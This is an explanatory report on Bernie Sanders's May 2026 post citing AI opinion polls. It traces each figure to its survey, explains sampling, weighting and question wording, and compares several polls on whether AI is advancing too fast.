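# Bernie Sanders's May 2026 post citing AI polls to demand regulation by Congress

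## What Sanders posted in May 2026, and how to read a poll

In a May 2026 post on the social network X, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, called on Congress to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He cited three poll figures: 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, 77% think it will eliminate entire industries, and 97% want rules for AI safety. He argued that Congress should listen to those people and "not just the billionaires" behind the technology.

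Sanders is the ranking member (the most senior member on the minority side) of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. He became nationally known for campaigning for public health insurance and taxes on the rich. By 2026, he had become "perhaps the loudest voice in America" on the dangers of AI, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*.

The post condensed an argument Sanders had been making for months. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026 (Congressional Record, via GovInfo), he told colleagues that Congress was "way, way behind" in understanding AI. The first question he asked them was who was pushing the technology. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers. He had also opened a newspaper essay, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*,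 with a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and only 5% thought the people leading its development represented their interests.

### The text, the date and the coverage

This report takes the wording of the post from press reports, mainly *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* on the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto. The article quotes two passages. In one, Sanders wrote that "Maybe, just maybe, it's time Congress listened to the American people" and regulated AI. The other reads "77% think entire industries will be eliminated". BeInCrypto only paraphrases what he wrote about the 70% and the 97%, so his exact words there are uncertain. This matters somewhat for the 97%, because "wants AI regulated", as the headline has it, is a stronger statement than "agrees that AI safety should be subject to rules".

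The date is also approximate. Digital Today, a South Korean trade site, dates BeInCrypto's article to 20 May and says Sanders had posted "recently". BeInCrypto credited the numbers to "Semafor and Gallup surveys", and the news outlet Semafor published the 70% figure on 18 May. If Sanders took the figure from Semafor, he wrote the post between 18 and 20 May.

The credit to Semafor is misleading, because Semafor did not conduct a survey. Semafor's *AI skepticism grows among US youth* is a news item of a few sentences that introduces the number with "Polls show" and does not name the pollster. The 70% matches an Economist/YouGov poll from the week before, which Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 14 May with the more exact figure of 71%. The 97% is older. A polling memo from Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists it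 as a September 2025 result from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project. A reader of the post could easily mistake the figures for the results of a single survey.

The post received little coverage. Digital Today retold BeInCrypto's story, and TodayOnChain's cryptocurrency news digest, *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, summarized it in a paragraph, so all three accounts rely on BeInCrypto's reporting. No fact-checker appears to have examined the figures, and no member of Congress appears to have answered the post directly. BeInCrypto did quote two Democratic senators, John Fetterman and Mark Warner, but they were harshly criticizing the data center bill. It also cited a Politico poll in which 44% of respondents said AI was developing too quickly, compared with Sanders's 70%, but did not explain the gap.

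The claim changed a little with each retelling. Sanders wrote that 77% "think" entire industries will be eliminated, while Digital Today wrote that 77% "worry" that this could happen. TodayOnChain dropped the percentage and wrote that many people fear for job security. These are three different claims, since someone may well expect AI to eliminate an industry and be pleased about it, or expect the workers to find other jobs.

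The number of people who saw the post is unclear, because Sanders has both the @BernieSanders account and a Senate account, and the reports do not specify which one he used. SocialPruf, an analytics firm, counted 15 million followers for @BernieSanders in November 2026 and an average of 672,000 views per post over the preceding year. The May post is not on the firm's list of the account's twenty most-viewed posts, all of which drew at least 3.85 million views. The top post on that list, a September call to pause AI development, drew 8.7 million.

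### The backlash of May 2026

The post itself made little news, but its subject was widely covered that week. On Friday, 15 May, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave the graduation address at the University of Arizona. When he told about 10,000 graduates that AI would touch every profession and every classroom, they booed, and they kept booing when he said he understood their fear. Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, described similar scenes on other campuses. At the University of Central Florida, jeers stopped the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield after she called AI the next industrial revolution. The audience cheered when she then remarked that AI had played no part in anyone's life only a few years ago.

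The music executive Scott Borchetta was booed at Middle Tennessee State University and told the graduates to "deal with it". Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) recounts that an AI system at Glendale Community College, outside Phoenix, read out wrong names as students crossed the stage and left some names out, and that the audience booed when the college president explained what had gone wrong.

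The graduates had personal reasons. Unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in a dozen years. Olivia Malone, who had just graduated from Arizona, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that the university discouraged students from using AI and penalized them when they did, then invited a champion of AI to address them. Sami Wargo, a new graduate of Marquette University in Milwaukee, had applied for around 30 jobs without success. Many of the job ads asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of Wargo's classes had banned it.

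Booing is weak evidence of what the public thinks, though. A few hundred loud people can fill a stadium with noise, and some of the heckling in Arizona was about the choice of Schmidt as speaker, which was controversial for reasons unrelated to AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gave graduates of Carnegie Mellon University much the same message and met no audible protest, according to Axios' *The new college graduation ritual* (2026). The article concludes that young people are not vehemently against AI and mostly fear being left behind by it. About half of Americans aged 14 to 29 told Gallup that they use AI daily or weekly.

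Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, published the same month, was much darker and cited survey data. Over 70% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. In other YouGov polling, negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Only 18% of young people told Gallup they felt hopeful about AI. Semafor's item gives the same three results without naming the pollsters. Developers had canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Executives at several leading AI companies were surprised when Axios brought up the poor polling.

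*From graduation boos to voter unease* (2026), an Agence France-Presse article published by The Star, summarized these developments on 20 May. It reported that a young man had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the California home of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in April, and that someone had fired shots at the door of an Indiana city council member who supported a data center. It also reported that President Trump, who rolled back AI safety requirements in 2025, had shifted his position. In the spring of 2026, his administration announced that it wanted to vet AI models before release and urged Congress to adopt national rules. Sanders was therefore not alone in asking Congress to act, though he and Trump may have wanted different laws.

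### What a poll can and cannot measure

A poll estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers of a small sample, often about a thousand people. Its accuracy depends heavily on how the pollster finds them. For a *probability panel*, the pollster picks addresses or telephone numbers at random and invites the people there to join, so nearly everyone in the country has a known chance of being asked. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and often for a small reward. The pollster picks a sample from this pool that resembles the population in age, sex, education and so on. Opt-in polls are faster and much cheaper, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways the pollster never recorded. In a poll about AI, for example, people who answer online surveys in their spare time may be more comfortable with technology than their neighbors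 of the same age and schooling.

Both kinds of panel need *weighting*, which corrects a sample that is lopsided in known ways. Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of those who answered. The pollster counts each young respondent twice and everyone else slightly less than once. If 60% of the young and 75% of the rest say AI is moving too fast, the raw result is 73.5% and the weighted result is 72%. Weighting can only correct imbalances in traits that the pollster measured and for which reliable population figures exist, so it can't correct for respondents being fonder of gadgets than the public if the pollster didn't record that.

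The *margin of error* is how far chance in drawing the sample would usually move a result. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. Out of 100 samples, 95 will give a result within that distance of the true value. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is about 2.8 percentage points for a result of 70% and about 1.1 for a result of 97%. It is smaller at 97% because results vary less from sample to sample when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

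Published margins of error are often wider than the formula suggests. The Miami Herald reported on a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll with 1,007 respondents and a margin of 4.2 points, although the formula gives at most 3.1 for a sample that size. The likely reason is weighting, which counts some answers more than others and makes the results less precise, in this case about as precise as a simple random sample of 540 people. The margin is even less reliable for opt-in panels, because the formula assumes that respondents were randomly selected and they were not.

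A poll's margin of error accounts for sampling chance but not for a skewed panel or a leading question, which usually matter more. Chance could explain a difference of three or four points between two polls of a thousand people each, but not the 26 points between Sanders's 70% and Politico's 44%. The cause of that gap must lie in the questions, the people who answered them or the dates.

Polls also differ in which people they are meant to represent. A survey of *adults* includes people who never vote and people who aren't eligible to. *Registered voters* are on the electoral rolls, and *likely voters* are those the pollster expects to turn out, usually based on their past voting and stated plans. The AI Policy Institute's June poll covered likely voters. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* draws on an online poll of 1,700 registered voters from September 2025, in which 66%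 believed that AI could be put to dangerous uses within a few years. Sanders wrote about "the American people", and a survey of adults is the right kind for a claim that broad, although a senator facing reelection has reason to care more about likely voters. The sponsor matters too, because whoever pays for a poll generally has a say in its questions, and Demand Progress campaigns for AI regulation.

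The wording of a question can also affect the answers, and pollsters can measure that effect by experiment. The polling firm Verasight randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question about another of Sanders's ideas, a law that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average, so a gap between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

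Small changes to a poll question can change the result a lot. People can agree that AI safety should be subject to rules without giving anything up. A *forced-choice question* makes respondents pick between policies and states the drawback of each, so its results are better evidence of what people would accept if the rules had drawbacks. As Sanders quoted it, the statement that entire industries will be eliminated has no date, so a respondent thinking of 2030 and one thinking of 2080 could both have agreed.

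### Four claims to test

Sanders's post makes four claims that evidence can support or undermine: Americans worry about the speed of AI development, they expect whole industries to vanish, they want rules, and Congress listens to billionaires instead of them. He gave a number for each of the first three. An opinion poll couldn't establish the fourth, because it can only record whom people believe Congress listens to. Testing that claim requires evidence about political spending, lobbying and what lawmakers have done with the bills in front of them.

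## The three surveys behind the figures

The three percentages in Sanders's post came from three pollsters, working for different sponsors over about a year. Gallup did its interviews in spring 2025, Blue Rose Research in March 2026 and YouGov in May 2026, about a week before the post. The 70% and the 97% are fairly easy to trace. The 77% is harder because BeInCrypto gave no source for it, and it also changed the most between the survey and the post.

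### 70%: the YouGov poll of May 2026

The Economist, a British weekly, sponsors a regular poll of Americans by the online polling firm YouGov. In the poll for 9 to 11 May, YouGov asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" (Economist/YouGov 2026, question 28). Of 1,549 adult citizens, 71% said it was moving too fast, 27% at the right pace and 2% too slowly.

Sanders probably took this number from Semafor's item of 18 May, which seems to have drawn on the previous day's Axios article and left out the pollster's name. No document confirms every step, but the rounding fits this account because anyone working from YouGov's own results would more likely have written 71%. The one-point difference did no harm, but omitting the pollster's name left readers with no easy way to find the survey question and check it.

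YouGov drew the respondents from its opt-in panel and surveyed them online. Of the 1,953 people who started, 181 quit partway. The firm removed another 162, mostly for poor data quality and a few for rushing or failing attention checks. That leaves 1,610, but YouGov doesn't explain why the published results cover only 1,549.

The firm then weighted the answers by gender, age, race, education, region, party, voter registration and voting in 2020 and 2024. One respondent counted as 0.05 of a person and another as 6.6. Registered voters made up 1,410 of the 1,549 respondents but only 74% of the weighted sample, so the other 139 represented about a quarter of the country's adult citizens, and each counted as almost three people on average.

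This is why Economist/YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.5 points, when the simple formula gives 2.5 for a sample that size. A common correction multiplies the simple margin by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights and their mean is 1. Here s is 0.989, so the margin is 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5 points. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 780 people. For a result of 71%, the margin is 3.2 points, so the likely range is 68% to 74%. If the panel's members are unusually comfortable with technology, that would probably lower the "too fast" share, so pointing this out would not help a critic of Sanders much.

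The question order gives little reason to suspect that earlier questions steered the answers. The question on pace was the first of the four published questions about AI, and it followed questions about Trump, the war with Iran, the death penalty, marijuana, guns and immigration. The lack of a "not sure" answer is a bigger concern. When the same poll asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term impact, 24% were not sure. The three answers on pace add up to 100%, so either respondents had no such option or YouGov left out those who chose it. Some of the 71% may have had no firm view and picked the answer that sounded prudent.

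"Too fast" is also vague. Respondents may have been thinking of the technology itself, employers replacing staff with it, or a chatbot added to their email without their asking. None of them told YouGov what the government should do about it.

YouGov reported that similar shares of Democrats (77%), independents (69%) and Republicans (68%) thought AI was moving too fast. By age, the share ranged from 64% of adults under 30 to 79% of those 65 and older. These groups are small, and the margin of error for the under-30s is 7 or 8 points by a rough calculation. The 15-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults is probably real, but the 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

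Sanders seems to have found the number in a Semafor item about a backlash "especially among young people". Yet young adults were the age group least likely to say that AI was moving too fast, and a third of them thought the pace was about right. They were more worried than other adults about jobs, though. Among adults under 30, 60% were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults. This worry was also more common among people with family incomes under $50,000 (56%) than among those with higher incomes (47%).

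Another result in the poll is closer to Sanders's argument about billionaires than the one he used. Nearly two-thirds of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone.

### 77%: a slide about worries

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 slide deck from Blue Rose Research, is a much better match for the 77% figure than the May YouGov poll. One slide shows how many people were concerned about each of six possible events. It reports that 77% were concerned about "entire industries being eliminated" by AI "faster than new ones can be created", and 19% were not. The YouGov poll also contains a 77%, but that is the share of Democrats who say AI is moving too fast.

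The post and the slide give the same percentage, and both use the words "entire industries" and "eliminated". Sanders also knew the slide, having quoted two other results from it and named Blue Rose Research in an earlier Fox News op-ed, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*. Blue Rose is therefore very likely the source of the 77%, though none of the press reports on the post names the firm.

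Blue Rose Research is aligned with the Democrats. Its founder, political consultant and pollster David Shor, discussed the firm's AI polling in *David Shor and Byrne Hobart on the Politics of a White-Collar Wipeout*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast recorded live at South by Southwest in Austin. The firm apparently made the slides for that recording, because a footnote in Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* links to the original file, which is named "3.16.26 Odd Lots AI Presentation".

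The slide's source line lists 6,594 respondents from online panels and the date 11 March 2026. A sample that large has little random error, but it is less clear whom it represents. The slide's heading refers to "voters", and Blue Rose weighted a late-2025 survey for a research group, described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), to match registered voters. If it did the same in March, the 77% that Sanders used to speak for "the American people" leaves out the large minority of adult citizens who are not registered.

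These are the slide's six items, slightly shortened:

| Possible event | Concerned | Not concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | 79% | 16% |
| Young people find fewer job opportunities because of AI | 79% | 17% |
| AI eliminates entire industries faster than new ones can be created | 77% | 19% |
| AI changes the job market and drives down wages for people like the respondent | 72% | 22% |
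| The respondent or a relative loses a job in the next year because of AI | 56% | 38% |
| The respondent or a relative loses a job in the next year (no cause given) | 52% | 42% |

In the Fox News op-ed, Sanders quoted the first and fifth rows and wrote both times that people were "concerned". Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* also kept the word for the industries item itself. In the May post, "concerned about" became "think" and "being eliminated" became "will be eliminated". Perhaps someone shortened a long survey item to fit on one line. Digital Today's retelling used "worry", which happens to be closer than "think" to what Blue Rose asked.

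The change matters because people can worry about things they don't expect. Homeowners insure against fire because it would ruin them, though few expect one. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of AI wiping out whole industries could sensibly tell a pollster that they are concerned about it.

In Blue Rose's survey, 56% were concerned about losing a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason in that time. Losing a job to AI can't be more likely than losing a job at all, so these answers do not make sense as forecasts. The 4-point gap is unlikely to be chance if some 6,600 people answered both items. Mentioning AI seems to have made the prospect of losing a job more worrying.

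The slide also uses "concerned" without separating the very concerned from the mildly concerned. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, 25% of respondents were very worried about AI replacing jobs that families depend on, 26% were somewhat worried, 25% were slightly worried and 24% were not worried at all. A writer could accurately report the worried share as 25%, 51% or 76%, depending on which groups they counted.

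Sanders's version also omits the second half of the item, "faster than new ones can be created". Digital cameras all but ended the business of developing film, and people who worked in it found other things to do. Someone who expects AI to do the same to call centers, and expects new industries to replace them, would agree with Sanders's sentence but have no reason to share the worry that Blue Rose asked about. Blue Rose didn't measure the share of Americans who think that AI will eliminate entire industries, which could be higher or lower than 77%.

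Sanders had access to polling on whether Americans expect AI to cut jobs. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 7 in 10 Americans thought it would, and Sanders had quoted that result correctly in his Wall Street Journal essay. A February poll by the Economist and YouGov gave a similar share, about two-thirds. In a Blue Rose survey of 2,716 people on 10 March, 67% distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. That distrust is closer to a prediction of job losses than concern is, though it is not quite the same as expecting them.

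About seven in ten Americans do expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so the public is pessimistic even without the misquotation. But that is a milder prediction than the end of entire industries, and the 77% figure is not evidence that they expect anything worse.

In the same deck, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. A high level of concern doesn't make AI a priority, because people can be concerned about something when a pollster brings it up and rarely think of it otherwise.

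### Is the Blue Rose report propaganda?

The partisan origin of the 77% figure gives critics another reason to dismiss it. *Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), attacks the whole deck. ITIF is a Washington think tank that favors the rapid spread of new technology and has taken funding from technology companies, so it isn't neutral either.

ITIF's main charge is that Blue Rose presents a Democratic messaging document as a study of public opinion. The last slide supports this, since it ranks political videos by how much each one increased support for Democrats. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), made for the climate coalition America Is All In, also fits that description because it includes tested lines for Democrats running for governor. But a pollster who tells campaigns what they want to hear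 will lose them elections, so a firm like this has good reason to measure opinion accurately, though it still chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

ITIF's best point about method is its objection to forced choices. Blue Rose asked whether the government should put more priority on helping workers who lose jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting" tech companies' profits, or on incentives for tech companies, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF argues that the question assumes workers and companies cannot both gain, and respondents who believed they could did have no option except "not sure". On the industries item, people only had to say whether they were concerned, not choose between two options.

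ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with loaded language about an economy "already rigged for the elite". That phrase is in the deck's introduction, which Blue Rose wrote for readers of the slides. The firm did ask respondents whether things in America are "rigged for the elite" or "mostly fair for everyone", and 64% chose "rigged", but that was in December 2025, in a different survey from the one with the industries item. Priming could explain some of the 77% only if the March questionnaire contained similar language before the list of worries. This is possible because the slides don't reproduce the full questionnaire, but ITIF offers no evidence for it.

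The complaint about selective presentation is weaker. According to ITIF, the deck buries an almost even split on AI's future, 44% optimistic to 41% pessimistic, and leads with the 69% who think an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide, under a heading that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF leaves out a third result from that slide, in which 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. On the slide's question about the pace of AI, 57% answered "too fast", well below YouGov's 71%, which suggests that Blue Rose did not select only the most alarming numbers.

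ITIF's objection to an ad script in the deck is better founded. The script claims that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and ITIF finds no credible basis for that figure. A false claim in an ad would be a serious fault in a campaign, but it could have affected the 77% only if the respondents saw the ad before they answered, and nothing on the slides suggests they did.

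ITIF never mentions the industries item, but its general complaint about slanted questions applies mildly to it. All six events on the list are bad, and the wording "How concerned are you" encourages people to find something to be concerned about. Blue Rose could have balanced the list by asking how hopeful people were about new kinds of work. Yet respondents did not just agree with everything, since their concern fell from 79% to 52% down the list and was lower for the events closest to their own lives. ITIF accepts that the public's anxieties are not manufactured and that fears of losing work to technology "deserve serious policy attention".

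None of these criticisms is a strong reason to reject the 77% as a measure of concern. The problem with the figure in Sanders's post is the changed verb, and Blue Rose did not make that change.

### 97%: rules, but whose?

The 97% is the largest number Sanders cites against "the billionaires." It comes from a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on keeping the United States ahead of its rivals in AI and other technologies. Its founder is the billionaire Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief. SCSP's involvement counts in the survey's favor, because the organization had no obvious reason to exaggerate the demand for regulation.

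The other questions reflect the sponsor's interests. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 85% of Americans agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already underway, and 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Their companion article, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, reports that 87% thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely. Senators who call Sanders's data center bill a gift to China could cite the same survey.

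The Gallup figure is the only one of the three known to come from a probability panel, which Gallup recruits by random sampling. It is also the oldest. Public Citizen listed it under September 2025, but Gallup asked the questions between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to an automated source check for Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. The figure was therefore a year old when Sanders used it, but the series had no newer one. Gallup did the next survey, described in its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), in June 2026. It reported that trust in AI was still low and that optimism about AI's effects on jobs and the economy had declined.

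Vigers and Lall write that 97% of Americans "agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations", and add at once that people differ on who should make them. The split was as follows:

- 54% said the US government should create rules for the private companies that develop AI.
- 53% said companies should work together on a shared set of rules.
- 16% said each company should be allowed to create its own rules.

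These shares add up to 123%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one. The 97% is probably everyone who chose at least one of the three. That would explain the near-unanimity, since even a respondent who wanted only OpenAI to write OpenAI's rules would count toward the 97%.

If that reading is right, the 97% who wanted rules includes 54% who chose government rules and 43% who did not. At most 16% chose individual company rules, so at least 27% (43 minus 16) wanted companies to agree on rules together and did not choose the government. Between 10% and 26% of respondents chose both government rules and shared company rules, the two most popular answers.

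The 43% may not oppose a law. Someone may have ticked shared company rules because engineers know the technology better than senators do, and still be happy for Congress to act. Another answer in the survey suggests that many felt this way: 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 26% wanted the government to maintain such rules but did not choose it to create rules for AI companies. The word "maintain" may explain this gap, since it suggests keeping something that already exists.

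Respondents also favored independent experts over the government to run safety tests on AI systems before release, by 72% to 48%, while 37% said each company should run them. Again, people could choose more than one answer. A law requiring independent testing might satisfy most of them, but Gallup did not ask about one, or about which particular rules people wanted to keep.

The 97% therefore doesn't fully match Sanders's demand that Congress regulate AI. The 54% matches it most directly and is still a majority. It is also more useful for judging his argument, because it excludes people who would leave the whole matter to the industry.

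### Verdict on each figure

| Figure in the post | Source and population | What people answered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Economist/YouGov, adult citizens, May 2026 | 71% said AI was moving too fast | Accurate |
| 77% | Very likely Blue Rose Research, probably registered voters, March 2026 | 77% were concerned about AI eliminating industries faster than new ones can be created | Altered in paraphrase: a worry became a prediction |
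| 97% | Vigers and Lall for Gallup, adults, spring 2025 | 97% wanted rules of some kind, 54% wanted government rules | Accurate, but broader than the demand it supports |

Listing the figures together also suggests that one large majority holds all three views. If the same people had answered all three surveys with these results, at least 45% of them would have to agree with all three, because the 29%, 23% and 3% who answered otherwise total 55%. Using the 54% who chose government rules instead of the 97% lowers that minimum to 2%. The real overlap is probably far larger, since people who worry about AI's speed are likely to worry about jobs too, but three separate surveys cannot show how large it is.

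Sanders could have cited other figures, already public when he posted, that were less striking but still showed majorities agreeing with him: 71% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, 70% think it will lead to fewer jobs, and 54% want the government to write rules for the companies building it.

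## How the "too fast" share changes with the question

In 2026, pollsters asked Americans at least seven times whether AI was moving too fast, and between 44% and 71% said yes. The 71% behind Sanders's figure was the highest result. Most of the variation seems to come from how pollsters worded the question and which answers they offered.

Two of the polls date from the same week in January. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,005 registered voters, conducted by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, 6 in 10 thought the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly. Blue Rose Research put the share at 57%. That figure appears in the March slide deck that Sanders's 77% comes from, but the slide dates the survey to 22–25 January.

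Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organization, put the "too fast" share at 63% in a February survey published in June, a month after Sanders's post. Politico reported its 44% in *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), using an April survey by the polling firm Public First. At the end of May, Economist/YouGov asked again with a new wording and got 65%. The newest result, 64%, comes from a late September poll by AP-NORC, a center that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026) describes the poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

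The last column of the table gives the "too fast" share among people who picked one of the three answers about pace.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Respondents | Question | Too fast / right pace / too slow / unsure or no answer | "Too fast" without the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, 22–25 January | 8,559 members of online panels | How people feel about "the current pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing" | 57 / 26 / 2 / 15 | 67% |
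| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Pace of the use of AI in the US (paraphrase) | about 60 / 30 / 6 / 4 | about 62% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | 63 / 19 / 2 / 16 | 75% |
| Public First for Politico, 11–14 April | 2,035 adults | Whether AI is developing too quickly (paraphrase) | 44 / other answers not reported | unknown |
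| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71 / 27 / 2 / none | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65 / 22 / 1 / 12 | 74% |
| Labow for AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US (paraphrase) | 64 / 27 / 8 / 1 | 65% |

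The table can't show whether alarm rose until May and then eased, because the pollster or the wording changes on every row. Four of these results were public when Sanders posted: Fox News, Blue Rose, Politico and the first YouGov poll. He used the highest of the four, which was also the most recent.

In every poll that reported the figure, at most 8% of respondents wanted AI to move faster. Even in the Blue Rose survey, 28 people said "too fast" for every one who said "too slowly".

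### Where the "not sure" answers go

YouGov's two polls are the best comparison because they used the same kind of sample less than three weeks apart. The "too fast" share fell from 71% in the May poll to 65% in the one that ended on 1 June. That may not mean the backlash was fading, because 12% of respondents in the later poll answered "Don't know", an answer that doesn't appear in the May results.

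Leaving out the June respondents who didn't pick one of the three answers about pace makes the two polls comparable. Of the remaining 88% (65 + 22 + 1), 74% said the pace was too fast (65/88), 25% said it was about right and 1% said it was too slow. The May results were 71%, 27% and 2%, so the apparent fall in the "too fast" share becomes a small rise. YouGov didn't claim that opinion had changed. Its article on the June poll gives both results and describes the May question only as "similar".

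This calculation assumes that people who don't know would split like everyone else if they had to choose, and they may not. If opinion stayed the same between the polls and the missing "Don't know" option explains the whole difference, then 6 of the 12 "Don't know" points went to "too fast" in May, 5 to "right pace" and 1 to "too slowly". That is a roughly even split between "too fast" and the other two answers, whereas people with a view chose "too fast" by almost three to one. Rounding and chance make this estimate very rough, but it suggests that about 6 points of the 71% came from people who would rather have said they didn't know.

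Blue Rose's question was almost the same as YouGov's in May. It added the word "current", spelled out "artificial intelligence" and offered the same three answers in the same words, plus "Not sure", which 15% chose. Excluding those respondents raises the "too fast" share from 57% to 67% (57/85). This narrows the gap between the two polls from 14 points to 4, and the different samples or the four months between the polls could easily explain the remaining gap.

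Pew also offered "Not sure", which 16% chose. Excluding them, the share who said "too quickly" rises from 63% to 75% (63/84). Pew showed some respondents "Too slowly" first, which guards against people choosing whichever answer is listed first.

Pew's result is within a point of YouGov's 74% in June, although Pew uses a probability panel and YouGov an opt-in panel. This is some reassurance that YouGov's use of volunteers did not distort its result much. But Pew's random recruitment has its own weakness, which is a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Only 12% of the people Pew approached answered its recruitment survey, and 74% of those agreed to join the panel. Of those who agreed, 40% were still active by February, and 87% of the active members Pew invited took this survey.

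The polls still don't all agree when unsure respondents are left out. AP-NORC's figure hardly moves, from 64% to 65%, and Fox's rises to only about 62%. The adjusted results range from 62% to 75%, about as wide a spread as in the raw results without Politico's.

Fox and AP-NORC also both asked about AI in the United States, while the known wordings of the other pollsters don't mention a country. They had the largest shares saying AI was moving too slowly, 6% and 8%, compared with 1% or 2% elsewhere. AP-NORC and the May YouGov poll both found 27% satisfied with the pace, so nearly all of the 7-point difference between their "too fast" shares is matched by a difference in "too slow." Mentioning the United States may remind some respondents of competition with China. A pollster could test this by naming the country to a random half of a sample, but these polls differ in too many other ways to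 show whether the wording mattered.

### What chance can explain

The 6-point drop between YouGov's two polls is unlikely to be due to chance alone. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.5 points for both, because weighting roughly halves the effective sample (the size of a simple random sample with the same precision).

The published margin of error, 3.5 points, is for a result of 50%. The margin is 3.2 points for a result of 71% and 3.3 for 65%. The margin for the difference between two independent polls with these results is √(3.2² + 3.3²), or 4.6 points. If both questions would get the same result from the whole population, chance would produce a gap of 6 points or more in only about one in a hundred pairs of polls. Without the "Don't know" answers, the gap is 3 points, well within what chance could produce.

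Published margins of error don't reliably show which of the seven polls is most precise, because the pollsters calculate them differently. Politico's poll had a margin of 2.2 points with 2,035 respondents, according to CMC Crypto News' *Most Americans Distrust Crypto, AI Ahead of PAC-Heavy Midterms* (2026). AP-NORC's had a margin of 2.9 points with slightly more respondents. Politico's margin and Fox's 3-point margin both match the simple formula, so they appear not to account for the precision lost to weighting. Pew accounts for that loss and limits it by trimming its most extreme weights. Its margin of 1.6 points implies an effective sample of about 3,750 out of 5,119.

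None of this comes close to explaining why Politico's 44% is 19 points below Pew's result. Even if weighting had halved Politico's effective sample, the margin of error on that difference would be only about 3.5 points.

### Why Politico got 44%

Politico calls the 44% a plurality, the largest share for any answer, but doesn't give the question or the other answers. CMC Crypto News wrote that 44% think AI is "advancing faster than they are comfortable with". If that was the wording, Public First asked about personal comfort rather than the right speed for the country. But the same article misreported a political committee's $75 million as $75 billion, so its paraphrase is weak evidence of the poll's wording.

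A large "don't know" share could explain part of the gap. On another question in the survey, 41% said special interest groups have too much influence over politics, 23% said the right amount and 12% said too little, which leaves 24% who said something else or had no view. If the same share had no view on the pace of AI, the 44% who said "too fast" would be 58% of those with a view. To match even AP-NORC's 65%, about 32% would need to have no view, twice the share Pew found.

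The results by past vote are consistent with this. In Politico's poll, 49% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 46% of Trump voters said AI was developing too quickly. Both shares are above the overall 44%, so the share among everyone else must be lower. If Harris and Trump voters each made up 30% of the sample, the share among the remaining 40% would be about 39%. Many people in that group probably didn't vote, and people who pay little attention to politics may be more likely to answer "don't know."

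Public First may also have offered more options or a pair of longer statements, which would reduce the share choosing any one answer. The 44% therefore doesn't contradict YouGov's 71%, and it doesn't mean the other 56% were happy with the pace.

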